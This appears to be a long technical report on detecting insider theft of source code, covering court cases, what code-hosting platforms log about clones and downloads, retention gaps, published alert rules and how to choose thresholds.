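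Waymo discovered the download only after Levandowski had left. It said it began to investigate after he and several colleagues had gone to the new company. In December 2016 a supplier mistakenly copied a Waymo employee on an email containing a drawing of an Uber circuit board that looked like Waymo's own. Investigators reconstructed the download from company logs, which became central evidence in the lawsuit. Waymo, like Google six years later, had the records but had not acted on them in time.

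Uber settled Waymo's civil suit in February 2018, during the trial, for shares worth about $245 million, so no jury decided whether Uber had used Waymo's secrets. In the criminal case, prosecutors charged Levandowski with 33 counts of trade secret theft. He pleaded guilty to one, which concerned a single document that tracked the project's progress. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*, the court sentenced him to 18 months, a $95,000 fine and $756,499.22 in restitution. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021, before he had begun the prison term.

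### Comparing the three discoveries

The Waymo interval in the table is an upper limit, which runs from the download to the lawsuit.

| Case | Period of copying | First copying to discovery | What led to the discovery | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google | Almost a year | 19 months | Public pitch to investors | Convicted of seven thefts; appealing |
| Li, xAI | One day, as alleged | 17 days | Routine review of security software logs | Allegations; temporary order |
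| Levandowski, Waymo | Mainly one bulk download | At most 14 months | Departures to a new rival | Guilty plea to one count; pardoned |

Company records supplied evidence in all three cases. They also led to the inquiry at xAI and to the interview at Google about the smaller December upload. Those two records were of data leaving the company, which is rarer and more suspicious than an engineer reading or copying code inside it. Repository records cover the earlier copying, which still looks like ordinary work.

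Courts can punish such thefts lightly. In another recent case, an Israeli citizen working in Arizona pleaded guilty to conspiring to steal semiconductor design data and was sentenced to time served, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli citizen sentenced after pleading guilty in US trade secret case*. A company deciding whether to report a theft has to consider whether a result like that is worth the publicity and the cost.

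### What larger collections of cases show

The CERT program at Carnegie Mellon University has collected insider cases for more than two decades and separates theft of intellectual property from fraud and sabotage. Nurse, Legg and colleagues summarize findings from its studies and related work up to the early 2010s in *A critical reflection on the threat from human insiders*. Those who stole intellectual property were more often scientists, engineers and other technical staff, and proprietary software and source code were among their usual targets. Almost 75% stole material they were authorized to access.

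That figure fits the cases of Ding, Li and Levandowski, and it means that access control has a limited effect. Permissions that stop engineers from reading other teams' code would not have prevented most of these thefts unless the company had also reduced what each engineer could read for their own work. The remaining quarter still matters. Nurse and colleagues warn against watching only people with legitimate access, and cite an employee who stole secrets worth more than $50 million from Ford without such access.

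The best-known finding is that many thefts happen close to resignation. CERT researchers analysed 48 cases of intellectual property theft for a 2011 report. Guidance that CERT published the same year recommends checking what departing employees did in the 30 days before they left, because many of the thieves in its cases had taken material in that period. Few people leave in any one month, so an analyst can check each of them with some care.

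Searching the 30 days before each resignation would have had mixed results in the three court cases. The search would have covered Li's alleged copying of the files, three days before he resigned. Levandowski's main download was about two weeks too early to be included. For Ding, the search would have reached back to 26 November 2023 and found the upload of 2 December, which Google already knew about, but none of the uploads from 2022 and early 2023. To catch gradual collection, a company has to keep and search at least a year of logs.

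Logs appear somewhat more useful in surveys than in the court cases. Nurse and colleagues cite a Kaspersky survey in which reports by co-workers helped to expose 47% of insider incidents, and IT staff who noticed irregularities in activity logs helped to expose 41%. They also cite PwC surveys in which the effectiveness of automated monitoring of suspicious transactions rose from 0% in 2005 to 18% in 2011. These figures are old and cover many kinds of incident. Payment fraud is also easier to detect than code theft in one respect, because a fraudulent payment leaves the company's accounts short, whereas a stolen repository is still on the server.

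### The selection problem

A detection rate is the number of thefts a company catches divided by the number that happen. Court cases are not enough to calculate it, because they include only some of the thefts that companies caught and none of those that nobody noticed. The three cases above therefore don't show whether companies catch most thieves or very few.

Companies also keep quiet about many of the thefts they do discover. In the Kaspersky survey, respondents told nobody outside the company in 59% of insider cases. PwC found that 18% of respondents had only issued a warning even for very serious fraud, and that in 4% of cases the company did nothing. Ding's case could easily have gone the same way if Google had not heard about the Beijing conference. Google might have recorded only a small upload, a signed statement and an ordinary resignation.

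The cases that reach court are also unrepresentative in other ways. A company has more reason to investigate someone who joins or founds a rival, and more reason to sue when it believes the loss is large. An engineer who takes code and stays in the job, or waits two years before using it, attracts much less attention. Selective investigation probably distorts the figures on resignation too. Investigators search the records of people who have just left, often for only the last few weeks, so they can miss earlier thefts. Some of the concentration around departure is likely real, since people changing jobs have a motive, but it is impossible to tell how much from the known cases.

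As with stolen accounts, thefts that a company stops early seldom become public. The known cases may therefore understate how well monitoring stops crude attempts, while providing very little information about attempts by patient employees.

To measure its detection rate, a company needs to know how many thefts were attempted. It can ask trusted staff to imitate thieves under supervision, without warning the analysts, and count how many the analysts catch. It can also thoroughly search the old logs of a random sample of employees, not just leavers. The second method finds real thefts, but only those that left a trace in the logs.

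## What clone, fetch and download logs record

GitHub logs each clone and fetch of a company's private repositories but deletes the entries after seven days. GitLab can report the same events as they happen but does not store them in its audit log. On either platform, a company can review a year of clones and fetches only if it was sending the events to its own storage throughout that year.

### From an engineer's command to a log entry

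When an engineer runs Git's clone command, Git contacts the platform over HTTPS or SSH and presents a token or key. The platform checks that the credential is valid and that its owner may read the repository. The server then lists the repository's branches and the latest commit on each. Git requests the commits it needs and lists any it already has. The server uses both lists to identify the missing data, compresses it into a single package and sends it. The platform then logs the clone.

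A fetch follows the same steps, except that the laptop already has most of the history. According to GitLab's *Repository egress*, clones, fetches and pulls (fetches that also merge the new changes into the engineer's own branch) all reach the server as the same command, git-upload-pack. On GitLab, SSH requests pass through a program called GitLab Shell and HTTP requests through Workhorse. Both programs forward the requests to Gitaly, the service that reads the repositories. GitLab reported about 165 million of these requests a day on a page it last changed in August 2024.

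Clones and fetches use the same command, so the platform has to work out which of the two took place. GitLab's *Source Code*, a plan for adding this feature, explains that the company first enabled it for everyone in version 18.3 but had to withdraw it because the part of GitLab that received the events accepted only usernames. It rejected events from build systems and servers that logged in with deploy tokens, which filled the logs with errors. GitLab enabled the feature for human users in version 18.10 and for all accounts in 19.0. Logs from older versions may not distinguish a new engineer's first clone from a colleague's routine fetch.

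A Git client does not request files by name during a clone or fetch, so the platform has no list of files to log. A user's first fetch in a long time can transfer more data than a clone of a small repository, so a detector that counts only clones will miss some large transfers.

### The fields of a GitHub event

GitHub has offered Git events to customers of Enterprise Cloud, its hosted plan for large companies, since April 2021 (GitHub, *Audit Log Git events and REST API are generally available*, 2021). GitHub's *Audit log events for your enterprise* lists the same fields for a clone as for a fetch. The table shows the most useful fields, with an invented example.

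| Information | GitHub's field name | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | action | git.clone |
| Time | @timestamp | 2 March 2026, 14:07:52 UTC |
| Account | actor | m-adeyemi |
| Repository | repo | example-robotics/motion-planner |
| Whether anyone can read it | repository_public | false |
| Type of connection | transport_protocol_name | http |
| Program | user_agent | git/2.47.1 |
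| Type of credential | programmatic_access_type | Personal access token (classic) |
| Fingerprint of the token | hashed_token | k7Rz…9Q= |
| Permissions of the token | token_scopes | repo |
| Identifier of the entry | _document_id | Xw41…tA |
| Network address | Shown only if an owner enables it | 203.0.113.24 |

The token's fingerprint is probably the most valuable field after a credential theft. GitHub computes this string from the token, but the string does not reveal the token. GitHub's *What are audit logs?* explains that an enterprise owner can use the log to identify every event performed with a particular token. An investigator who knows which token leaked can therefore list the repositories the thief copied with it, provided the entries still exist. The program name is much weaker evidence because the program reports it and a thief can change what the program reports.

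The IP address behind an action could distinguish a thief from the account's owner, but GitHub hides it by default. GitHub's *Displaying IP addresses in the audit log for your enterprise* describes a setting that reveals addresses for both new and existing events, so a company can still turn it on after discovering a theft. The setting helps only with entries GitHub has not yet deleted, and copies the company exported earlier probably still lack the addresses. GitHub shows no address for actions by bots or automated systems, which could matter in a theft like the one from Grafana Labs, where the attacker apparently used an automated account. GitHub also records the country an action came from, which can expose some outsiders but not one in the same country as the account's owner.

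GitHub's clone and fetch events have no field for the number of bytes or the files transferred. Build systems often save time by making a shallow clone, which contains only recent commits. A shallow clone can produce the same entry as a full clone with fifteen years of history. Clone and fetch events also lack the two fields that mark an account as a bot or an AI agent, which GitHub includes in many other events.

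GitLab records how many bytes the server sent to the user during a fetch. GitLab's *Audit event schema and examples* includes a sample fetch in which the server sent 1,048,576 bytes (1 MiB). An analyst can compare this number with the size of the repository. If an engineer who has had a copy for two years receives close to the full size again, the engineer has probably made a second copy, and the analyst can ask where it is.

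### Archives, programs, browsers and forks

An engineer can get the same code without the clone command. GitHub logs some of these routes more thoroughly than others.

| Route | What GitHub logs | Condition | Kept by GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone or fetch | One event per operation | Available through the API, exports and the stream, not on the web page | 7 days |
| Zip archive of the files | One event per download | None | 180 days |
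| Request through the API | One event per request, for some kinds of request | An owner has to enable it; appears only in the stream | Not kept |
| Reading a file in the browser | No event type | None | Not kept |
| Fork | No event type of its own | None | Not applicable |

A zip archive contains the files as they stood at one moment, without the history. GitHub logs the download of an archive as an ordinary event and keeps the entry for 180 days, about 25 times as long as the entry for a clone, even though a clone usually copies more data. Programs as well as people create these entries, and Datadog, which sells monitoring software, offers a detection rule for accounts that use OAuth tokens to download many archives in a short time. GitLab has a separate event type for zip downloads. According to GitLab's *Event type information in streaming audit event for project download*, these events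 appear in both the audit event stream and the stored audit log, whereas clones appear only in the stream.

Programs can also request files one at a time through a platform's API (its interface for programs). GitHub includes API requests in the stream only if an enterprise owner turns this on, and then only requests to what it calls "security relevant endpoints". A company that relies on this record should test whether reading a file through the API creates an entry.

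GitHub's list of events has no entry for reading code in the browser. Reading this way is probably too slow for rebuilding a large system, but it is fast enough for a thief who wants one method or one configuration file.

A fork is a copy of a repository that stays on the platform under a different owner. GitHub logs the creation of repositories, which presumably includes forks made inside the company's own organizations. But if employees manage their own GitHub accounts, the company's log omits their activity in repositories that those accounts own, so it would probably not show a later clone of a fork in a personal account. Companies can close this gap by forbidding forks of private repositories.

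### Seven days of history

GitHub keeps ordinary audit events for 180 days and Git events for seven days. The audit log's web page never shows Git events, so administrators can't use it to find a suspicious clone. On GitHub Enterprise Server, the self-hosted version, an administrator has to enable Git events first, and they do not appear in search results.

The period is probably short mainly because of volume. GitHub's *Audit log streaming is now in public beta*, from 2021, predicted that Git events would make up most of any enterprise's events. GitLab's *Git fetch actions*, a proposal for the feature, says that an ordinary audit event for every Git action would produce too much data to keep, so GitLab doesn't store the events and sends them only to customers who want to capture them.

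Companies usually keep a longer history by streaming events. The platform sends each event to a destination the company chooses, such as cloud storage or a log search product, where the company can keep it for as long as it likes. GitHub streams only events that happen after the company enables the stream. A company that enables it the morning after a theft therefore has to export the night's events separately before the seven days run out.

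Interrupting the stream can leave a gap in the logs. While an owner has the stream paused, GitHub holds events for seven days and delivers them when the stream resumes. After a ten-day pause, the stream restarts from a week earlier, so the first three days of events are never delivered. After a pause of three weeks or more, it restarts from the present, and the company loses the whole period. If the destination is Datadog, even a weekend pause can lose data, because Datadog rejects logs more than 18 hours old. GitHub also checks each stream every 24 hours and emails the owners if it finds a faulty setting. They must fix it within six days to avoid losing events. For a self-hosted release that it retired in August 2026, GitHub described the same health check but did not describe a pause function or a buffer.

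Enterprise owners can pause or delete a log stream at any time, and an owner could be the person stealing code. The security team should therefore investigate when events stop arriving, especially if the platform's build system normally produces them all day.

Duplicate entries cause a smaller problem. GitHub guarantees that it will deliver each event at least once, so network trouble can make the entry for one clone arrive twice, and an alert set to fire at fifty clones could fire after fewer. The receiving system can usually prevent this by discarding entries whose identifier it has already received. GitLab suggests using its event identifier for the same purpose.

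Instead of streaming events, a company can request new ones from GitHub's API at regular intervals. Splunk, which makes log search software, gives the limit as 1,750 requests an hour with up to 100 records each. That allows 175,000 events an hour, or 4.2 million a day, which is ample for most companies. A very large company with a busy build system could exceed this limit, and its collector would fall further behind until GitHub began deleting events the collector had not yet read. Events are also permanently lost if the collector breaks and nobody notices for more than a week.

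### Other platforms

| Platform | Record of clones and fetches | Detail | Kept on the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Enterprise Cloud | Separate events | Repository and credential, but no size | 7 days |
| GitLab | Stream only | Repository, key and number of bytes | Not stored in the audit log |
| Azure DevOps | Unclear | Account, address and action; token use not logged | 90 days |
| Perforce | Optional server log | One line for each file sent | Until an administrator deletes it |

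GitLab's *Add git audit streaming events* describes events meant to show administrators who had downloaded a repository, "especially before the person leaves the job". The events cover SSH, HTTP and the download button. However, GitLab's *Audit event types* lists streaming as a feature of Ultimate, the company's top subscription tier, so customers on Premium, the tier below, get most stored events but no record of clones in their audit log. Those who run GitLab on their own servers may be able to use the GitLab Shell and Workhorse log files instead. On GitLab's own service, these files contain the project, the time and the number of bytes for each transfer.

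Azure DevOps is Microsoft's platform for storing and building code. Microsoft (2019) named "code downloads" among the events its audit log would record. The current guide, Microsoft's *Access, export, and filter audit logs*, describes the log as a record of changes, such as new permissions and deleted resources. A clone changes nothing on the server, so the log may not record it. A defender should test this by making a trial clone and looking for it in the log. *Auditing events list* says the log covers the creation and revocation of access tokens but not their use, which would make a theft like CrowdSec's hard to trace to a particular token. Auditing is still in preview and requires Microsoft's identity service, Entra ID. As on GitHub, *Create audit streaming* recommends streaming for customers who want to keep events beyond the platform's limit.

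Perforce can produce the most detailed record of the four. An administrator can turn on an audit log that adds a line whenever the server sends a file's contents to a user. Each line records the user, workspace, network address, command and file revision. An investigator could use the log to list the exact files an engineer received over a year. The log grows quickly because syncing a directory of 50,000 files can add 50,000 lines, so companies may leave it off.

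### What the records leave out

These records all cover a server sending data, and they end when the data reaches the engineer's machine. The platform cannot log the engineer later reading the copy or moving it to a USB drive or a personal cloud account. xAI's evidence of such a transfer came from security software.

Old copies leave an even larger gap in the logs. An engineer who cloned a repository for good reasons three years ago can take that copy without contacting the server. If the company began streaming its logs two years ago, its log store won't include the original clone either, and the only trace may be a long series of fetches by someone who never seems to have cloned anything. Backup servers and build machines also hold copies, and stealing the code from one of those leaves no entry in the platform's logs.

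The account in a log entry is not always a person. When a server uses a deploy key on GitLab, the event lists the key's name as its author. Several engineers may be able to log in to the machine that holds the key, and the platform cannot identify which of them used it. Shared accounts cause the same problem on any platform. GitLab partly solves this for service accounts that act on behalf of a human user, because their events also name that user. In other cases, an investigator needs the machine's login records, which another team may hold and which may have a different retention period.

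If a repository becomes public by mistake, the logs may not record who copied it. GitLab does not record Git operations by people who are not signed in. GitHub omits some activity in public repositories from the company's log when employees use accounts they manage themselves. GitHub does log the visibility change and keeps that entry for 180 days, so the company can find out when the repository became public.

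### A week, a month and four months later

In a hypothetical case, an engineer at a company using GitHub Enterprise Cloud clones twelve private repositories on 2 March, downloads a thirteenth as a zip archive and reads forty files of a fourteenth in the browser. The table shows what an investigator could learn from the platform's records, depending on when the company becomes suspicious.

| Question | Within a week | After a month | After four months |
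|---|---|---|---|
| Which twelve repositories did the engineer clone? | Yes | Only from a stream or earlier export | Only from a stream or earlier export |
| Which token did the engineer use for the clones? | Yes | Only from a stream or earlier export | Only from a stream or earlier export |
| Did the engineer download the archive? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the investigator widens the date range |
| Which forty files did the engineer read? | No | No | No |
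| Where did the copies go? | No | No | No |

The first week matters most, and the investigator should export the Git events before doing anything else, because each day of delay loses a day of history. GitHub logs such an export and the period it covers, so an engineer with owner rights who has been checking what the log contains may also have left a record of doing so.

After a month, a company without a stream or an export has lost the log entries for the twelve clones but still has the one for the archive, so the theft looks smaller than it was. The remaining entries can still help, since they include changes to permissions, repositories and applications. Little has changed by four months, but GitHub displays only the last three months by default, and an investigator who doesn't know this may conclude that there is nothing to find. The archive entry disappears at the end of August. CrowdSec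 could not find the stolen token in its logs after about four months, which is what one would expect if it had no stored Git events.

A log stream preserves the clone records for as long as the company keeps them. It does not fill in the last two rows of the table, but it lets the investigator estimate the worst case, which is that the engineer has everything in those twelve repositories up to the date of the last fetch. The company should check whether those repositories together make a usable copy. In a monorepo, the engineer may have all the company's code, as may most of their colleagues.

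The difference between the two companies is much greater when the copying is gradual. If the engineer had cloned one repository a month for a year, a company that relied on GitHub's seven days of logs could never have seen more than one of the twelve clones at a time. A company would need to have been streaming its logs for 19 months to find copying as old as Linwei Ding's first upload at Google.

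## Download limits and fixed alert rules

The simplest detector of bulk cloning counts how many different repositories an account copies in a set period and acts when the count passes a fixed limit. It needs no baseline, so a company can set it up in an afternoon, and an analyst can explain why it was triggered. The company must choose the limit, the period, which kinds of copying to count, and whether to block the account or only send an alert.

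Counting distinct repositories avoids many of the false alarms that counting log entries would cause, because a build job that clones one repository fifty times in a morning adds only one to the count. The method doesn't work in a monorepo, where nobody's count can exceed one.

### GitLab's built-in limit

GitLab includes such a detector in its Ultimate tier. Administrators can apply it to a whole server, as GitLab's *Git abuse rate limit (administration)* explains. GitLab's *Git abuse rate limit* describes a version for a single group, a set of repositories under common management.

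| | Whole server | One group |
|---|---|---|
| Number of repositories | 0 to 10,000 (0 turns the limit off) | 0 to 10,000 (0 turns the limit off) |
| Longest period | 864,000 seconds (ten days) | 86,400 seconds, which GitLab labels "10 days" |
| Exempt | Server administrators, deploy tokens, deploy keys | Owners of the top-level group, deploy tokens, deploy keys |
| Effect of a ban | The user cannot sign in or reach any non-public group | The user loses the group and its non-public subgroups, but keeps unrelated groups |

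The longest period stated for the group version must be a mistake, since 86,400 seconds is one day. An owner who wants to count downloads over a longer period would need to test whether GitLab accepts it.

If automatic banning is on, GitLab refuses the first download above the limit, bans the user and emails the administrators, according to GitLab's *Auto-ban users exceeding project downloads limit within a time period*. With a limit of 50, a thief can therefore download 50 repositories before being banned. If automatic banning is off, GitLab only sends the email. An administrator can lift a ban manually.

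GitLab has widened its definition of a download. It first counted clones, fetches and pulls. GitLab's *Include repo archiving via UI and API in projects download throttling* added archives that users download through the web page or the API, and forks now count too. GitLab does not list reading files in the browser as a download.

Counting fetches greatly affects which limit to choose. An engineer who updates sixty existing copies every morning reaches a count of sixty before starting work, without making any new clones. The server-wide version probably counts fetches too, because the original code change covered them, although the documentation doesn't mention them.

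The exemptions are harder to justify because administrators and group owners can usually read the most code, which makes their accounts the most useful to steal. Exempting deploy keys and deploy tokens avoids false alarms from build systems, but a thief can steal those credentials too. A company can also exempt up to 100 more users by name.

GitLab suggests running the limit with bans off at first, to find the right values before anyone loses access. Administrators rarely know how many repositories engineers download in a day, and a wrong guess could lock out a whole team during a release. But the trial tests only one limit at a time, because the emails name only the users who exceed the current limit. A company that already streams its Git events can count each engineer's downloads over the past month and compare every possible limit at once.

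### Limits that protect the server

Platforms also have ordinary rate limits, which keep heavy traffic from slowing the service. These limits count operations rather than distinct repositories. According to GitLab's *Git operations rate limits*, a user who connects over SSH can by default run each Git command 600 times a minute on each project. A newer limit, still in beta, allows each user 6,000 operations a minute across all repositories. It does not cover clones over HTTP, and the separate limit on logged-in HTTP traffic is off by default on self-hosted servers.

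In a single minute, a thief could request all of the roughly 3,800 repositories taken from GitHub without reaching 6,000 operations. GitHub's *Repository limits* recommends at most 15 read operations a second per repository, again to avoid slow performance. Someone who clones each repository once will not come near that rate. Defenders should not count either kind of limit as protection against theft.

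### Four published counting rules

A company can do the same counting outside the platform, in the product that receives its log stream. The product runs a saved search every few minutes and raises an alert if the result passes a threshold. Several vendors publish rules for GitHub that customers can copy and adjust.

Elastic, which makes log search software, has two alert rules for cloning. *High Number of Cloned GitHub Repos From PAT* (2023) counts the private repositories cloned with one token, and *GitHub Exfiltration via High Number of Repository Clones by User* (2025) counts every clone by one user. Google Cloud's rule, written for its own security product, looks for a burst of cloning soon after a user gives a new token access to the company's code. Datadog's rule, *GitHub personal access token granted and used*, has two thresholds.

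| Rule | What it counts | Threshold | Period | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic, by token | Different private repositories | 10 | About 6 minutes | Low |
| Elastic, by user | Clone events, including public repositories and repeats | 25 | 9 minutes | Medium |
| Google Cloud | Different non-public repositories, after a new token grant | More than 5 | 30 minutes | High |
| Datadog | Different repositories cloned with a personal access token | 5 and 10 | Not published | Low and medium since January 2025 |

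The thresholds differ by a factor of about five, and none of the three companies publishes a measured false positive rate with its rule. The severity and noise ratings suggest that false alarms are common. Elastic labels its token rule "Noise: Medium", and in January 2025 Datadog lowered the severity of both its alerts by one step, although the rule's description still gives the old levels. In August 2025 Datadog switched to counting distinct repositories.

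Elastic's token rule also has a serious gap because it covers OAuth and fine-grained tokens but omits the broader classic tokens. A company that still allows classic tokens should add them to the search. The user rule counts clones made with any credential, but it also counts repeated clones of the same repository, so one busy build account can trigger it with a single repository.

Google Cloud based its rule on intelligence about a group that took over developers' accounts, created new tokens and cloned everything the accounts could reach. Most thieves in 2026 stole existing tokens, and the rule would miss them unless the owner happened to have granted a token access in the previous half hour. Google Cloud lists a separate rule that detects high numbers of clones without requiring a recent grant of access.

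The rules give odd results for the two engineers described earlier, who each clone the same eleven repositories, one for a new laptop and the other for a rival. If both use a script that finishes within six minutes, Elastic's token rule can flag both, while the user rule flags neither. Google Cloud's rule flags the innocent engineer if she creates a fine-grained token for her new laptop, but misses the thief because he uses his usual token.

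To reduce false alarms from new laptops, Google Cloud suggests alerting only if the cloning comes from a commercial VPN, a service that hides a user's real network address, because the group it had in mind used them. This condition should remove most of the false alarms, but the rule will then miss any employee who clones from the office. It also works only if the company has configured GitHub to include network addresses in the log.

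### Rules for first-time events

Other rules ignore volume and look for something an account or token has not done before. Elastic publishes rules for several such events:

- A token appears with a program name that it has not used in the last 14 days (Elastic's *First Occurrence of User Agent For a GitHub Personal Access Token (PAT)*).
- A token touches a private repository that it has not touched in the last 14 days (Elastic's *First Occurrence of Private Repo Event from Specific GitHub Personal Access Token* (2023)).
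- Someone clones or changes a private repository from an unusual network address (Elastic's *Github Activity on a Private Repository from an Unusual IP* (2025)).

Datadog has a rule for an unusual number of clones, *GitHub anomalous number of repositories cloned by user*. It warns that a spike is likely when new staff join.

Each of these events is common in legitimate work. Engineers update Git, work from hotels and join new projects. An engineer returning from a three-week holiday has no recent history, so almost everything they do counts as new. Elastic gives all three of its rules a low severity and treats the first two as building blocks, whose alerts an analyst would not normally investigate one by one.

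Elastic's *GitHub UEBA* combines such signals by raising a medium-severity alert when one user triggers five different rules within an hour. Elastic's *Detecting account compromise with UEBA detection packages* recommends an observation period for a new set of rules, during which the company adds exceptions and sends no alerts to its analysts. GitLab recommends a similar period for its limit.

Combining signals reduces false alarms mainly by concentrating on outsiders. An outsider with a stolen token could plausibly set off five rules, because the program, the network address, the repositories and the amount of cloning may all be new for that account. When an employee steals code on a company laptop with their usual token, the repositories may be new to the token and the amount of cloning may be high, but the program and the address are the same as on any other day.

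### What Datadog found on GitHub

Datadog's *Coordinated GitHub API enumeration and access token abuse* (8 July 2026) provides some evidence of how real intruders appear in these fields. From October 2025, Datadog's researchers followed several overlapping campaigns that mapped companies' presence on GitHub, including their repositories and staff. The campaigns used more than 50 "ghost" accounts, which their owners had created two to five years earlier and left idle. The owners then typically used them for one to three weeks against many organizations.

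Most of the requests were for public data, and GitHub answered them normally, so they produced no failed logins for a defender to notice. One campaign, in December and January, used tokens stolen from real users. Dozens of legitimate accounts sent requests to a single organization within a few minutes and tried but failed to reach commits in its private repositories.

Datadog describes one case of confirmed access to private code. A program identifying itself as "repo-dumper" cloned and read material in one organization's private repository. Datadog already knew both accounts involved from earlier failed attempts. None of the counting rules above would have triggered an alert, because the case involved a single repository. The useful clues were the program's name and the accounts' history.

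Datadog advises defenders to watch the program name, the token type, the attempted action and, where the log has it, the network the request came from. It suggests focusing on successful requests to private repositories, since scans of public data are so common. It also recommends learning which program names are normal in the company, because employees increasingly write their own small tools, some with names similar to those of the intruders' programs.

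The advice is sound, but the name "repo-dumper" was careless, and other intruders chose names that sound like ordinary analytics tools. The stolen-token campaign also exposes a weakness in limits that count requests by account. If forty accounts each make a few requests, no single count is high. A company can partly correct for this by also counting how many accounts share an unfamiliar program name or network in the same hour.

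### Choosing a limit for 1,000 engineers

Suppose a company has 1,000 engineers and many small repositories, and it counts how many different repositories each engineer clones in a day. The invented figures below describe an average working day with no theft. Three engineers are making company-wide changes, such as replacing an outdated library. Seven have just joined or received a new laptop.

| Repositories cloned that day | Ordinary work | New starters and laptops | Company-wide changes | All |
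|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 700 | 0 | 0 | 700 |
| 1–4 | 248 | 0 | 0 | 248 |
| 5–9 | 32 | 2 | 0 | 34 |
| 10–24 | 8 | 3 | 0 | 11 |
| 25–49 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 50–99 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 or more | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

To count the false alarms at a given limit, the company adds up everyone at or above it. At 25 repositories, that is 5 + 1 + 1 = 7 people. The next table assumes 250 working days a year and 15 minutes of an analyst's time per alert.

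| Alert at | False alarms a day | False alarms a year | False positive rate, per engineer per day | Analyst time a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 52 | 13,000 | 5.2% | 13 hours |
| 10 | 18 | 4,500 | 1.8% | 4.5 hours |
| 25 | 7 | 1,750 | 0.7% | 1.75 hours |
| 50 | 2 | 500 | 0.2% | 30 minutes |
| 100 | 1 | 250 | 0.1% | 15 minutes |

A threshold of 25 keeps alerts within the ten investigations a day that Kantchelian and colleagues allowed for at Google, but a threshold of 10 produces too many. Even at 25, if one thief a year cloned in bulk, 1,750 of the year's 1,751 alerts would be false. An analyst who has closed a thousand alerts because someone was setting up a new laptop may well close the real one for the same reason.

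The company can remove many of these alarms because it knows their causes. The two people above 50 are making company-wide changes, which somebody presumably approved. If the company excludes all three people in that group, the alarms at 25 fall from seven to four, and those at 50 fall to zero. But an excluded account can copy everything unnoticed, and these accounts need wide access to do their work. Giving each person a higher limit until the project ends would be safer. GitLab's settings only let the company exclude people, so it would have to build the higher limit into its own alert rule.

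Averages also don't show how bad the worst days are. If twenty graduates join on one Monday and behave like the seven people in the table, about six will clone 25 or more repositories, and an automatic ban at 25 would lock them out for part of their first day. The company could raise the limit for that week or give new starters laptops with the code already on them.

These figures cover clones only. GitLab also counts fetches, so every engineer's total would be higher there, and the right limit probably would be too. Totals and suitable limits are lower over shorter periods, since a person who clones thirty repositories over eight hours will not set off a nine-minute rule. A thief who works as slowly could also avoid that alert. CrowdSec lost about 170 repositories in one day, and if the attacker had spread them evenly over 24 hours, Elastic's nine-minute rule would have counted only about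 one in each period. A daily limit of 50 would have caught the theft, so it makes sense to run a daily count alongside a short one.

### Alert or block

Trigger.dev, a software company, has published unusually exact times for a bulk cloning attack. In November 2025, malware stole an engineer's GitHub credentials. An attacker began cloning repositories at 22:36 UTC on 24 November and had copied 73 by 22:39. Three more waves followed within half an hour. In all, the attacker made 669 clone requests for public and private repositories.

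GitHub's audit log recorded the cloning, but nobody at Trigger.dev noticed it. The company found out 17 hours after the attacker's first access, when the attacker began overwriting code and closing pull requests, which filled a Slack channel with notifications. Staff removed the compromised account from the company's GitHub organization within about four minutes.

Elastic wrote its 25-clone rule three weeks later and lists the Trigger.dev case among its references. The rule would have easily detected the first wave, but it runs only every eight minutes. If the staff had then taken four minutes to respond, the attacker would have had about twelve minutes, enough for the first wave and the start of the second. That is close to the best result an alert could achieve, and a real response would probably have taken longer because it was late evening in Germany, where the engineer lives.

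Several of the later waves were about the same size as the first, which suggests that the attacker copied many of the same repositories again. If so, the attacker had most of the code after three minutes, and even a twelve-minute response would have protected little of it. An automatic block at 50 repositories would have stopped the first wave about two-thirds of the way through.

Blocking is therefore the better response to very high counts. An engineer banned by mistake loses some hours of work and an administrator loses a few minutes, but the company cannot get a stolen repository back. In the invented company, a block at 50 would affect almost nobody once the people making company-wide changes had their own arrangements. Counts between 25 and 49 mostly have innocent causes, so an alert suits them better. GitLab can enforce the block itself, while a rule over the streamed log sends the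 alerts. A company on GitHub could connect its rule to a script that removes the account, though the script could act only after the log entry arrived and the rule ran.

An attacker can avoid a download limit or alert by stealing the credentials of an exempt account. The attacker at Grafana Labs apparently used a bot account, which many companies would exempt from a limit because bots copy so much. Elastic's advice for reducing noise includes exceptions for automated processes and a list of "frequent cloners". Companies should at least give each exempt account its own limit, set slightly above what it downloads on its busiest normal day.

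For employees, a block mainly prevents last-minute bulk downloading, such as an engineer cloning a hundred repositories on the evening before resigning. It does little against gradual collection, because GitLab counts downloads over a period of at most ten days.

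## Detecting gradual collection from an engineer's own history

An engineer who clones two or three extra repositories a day stays below the usual fixed limits, and after six months has about 300 of them. Detecting this requires a record of what the engineer normally works on. Gates, Li and colleagues tried this approach in *Detecting Insider Information Theft Using Features from File Access Logs* (2014), using a year of logs from a commercial source code repository. They assumed that the files a person accesses this month resemble the ones they accessed before, so a newly accessed file is more suspicious the less it resembles the files in that person's history.

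Their method scores every file a person accesses and combines the scores into one number for that person. An analyst would then investigate the people with the highest numbers. The method ignores the order in which a person opened the files and how often they opened each one.

### Scoring a new file

The method starts by comparing a file the person has just accessed with one from their history. The score is 0 if they are the same file and rises to 1 as they become less alike. Gates and colleagues tried several formulas, most of which use the folder tree. In the table, *a* is the number of steps from the newly accessed file up to the lowest folder that contains both files, and *b* is the same count for the file from the person's history. *A* and *B* are the corresponding counts up to the root, the folder at the top of the tree.

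| Score | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | 0 if the files are the same, otherwise 1 | Whether the two are the same file |
| Full distance | (a + b) ÷ (A + B) | The path through the tree from one file to the other |
| Lowest common ancestor | a ÷ A | How far the new file is from the point where the paths meet |
| Log of lowest common ancestor | log(a + 1) ÷ log(A + 1) | The same, with a smaller penalty for files near the root |
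| Overlap of users | 1 − (people who used both ÷ people who used either) | Whether the same people use both files |

A small invented folder tree shows how the scores differ.

```
root
├── planner
│   ├── notes.md
│   ├── routes
│   │   ├── cost.py
│   │   └── graph.py
│   └── maps
│       └── tiles.py
└── vision
    └── training
        └── loss.py
```

Suppose an engineer's history contains only cost.py, which is three steps below the root, so *B* is 3.

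| File accessed now | a | b | A | Equality | Full distance | Lowest common ancestor | Log version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cost.py | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| graph.py | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
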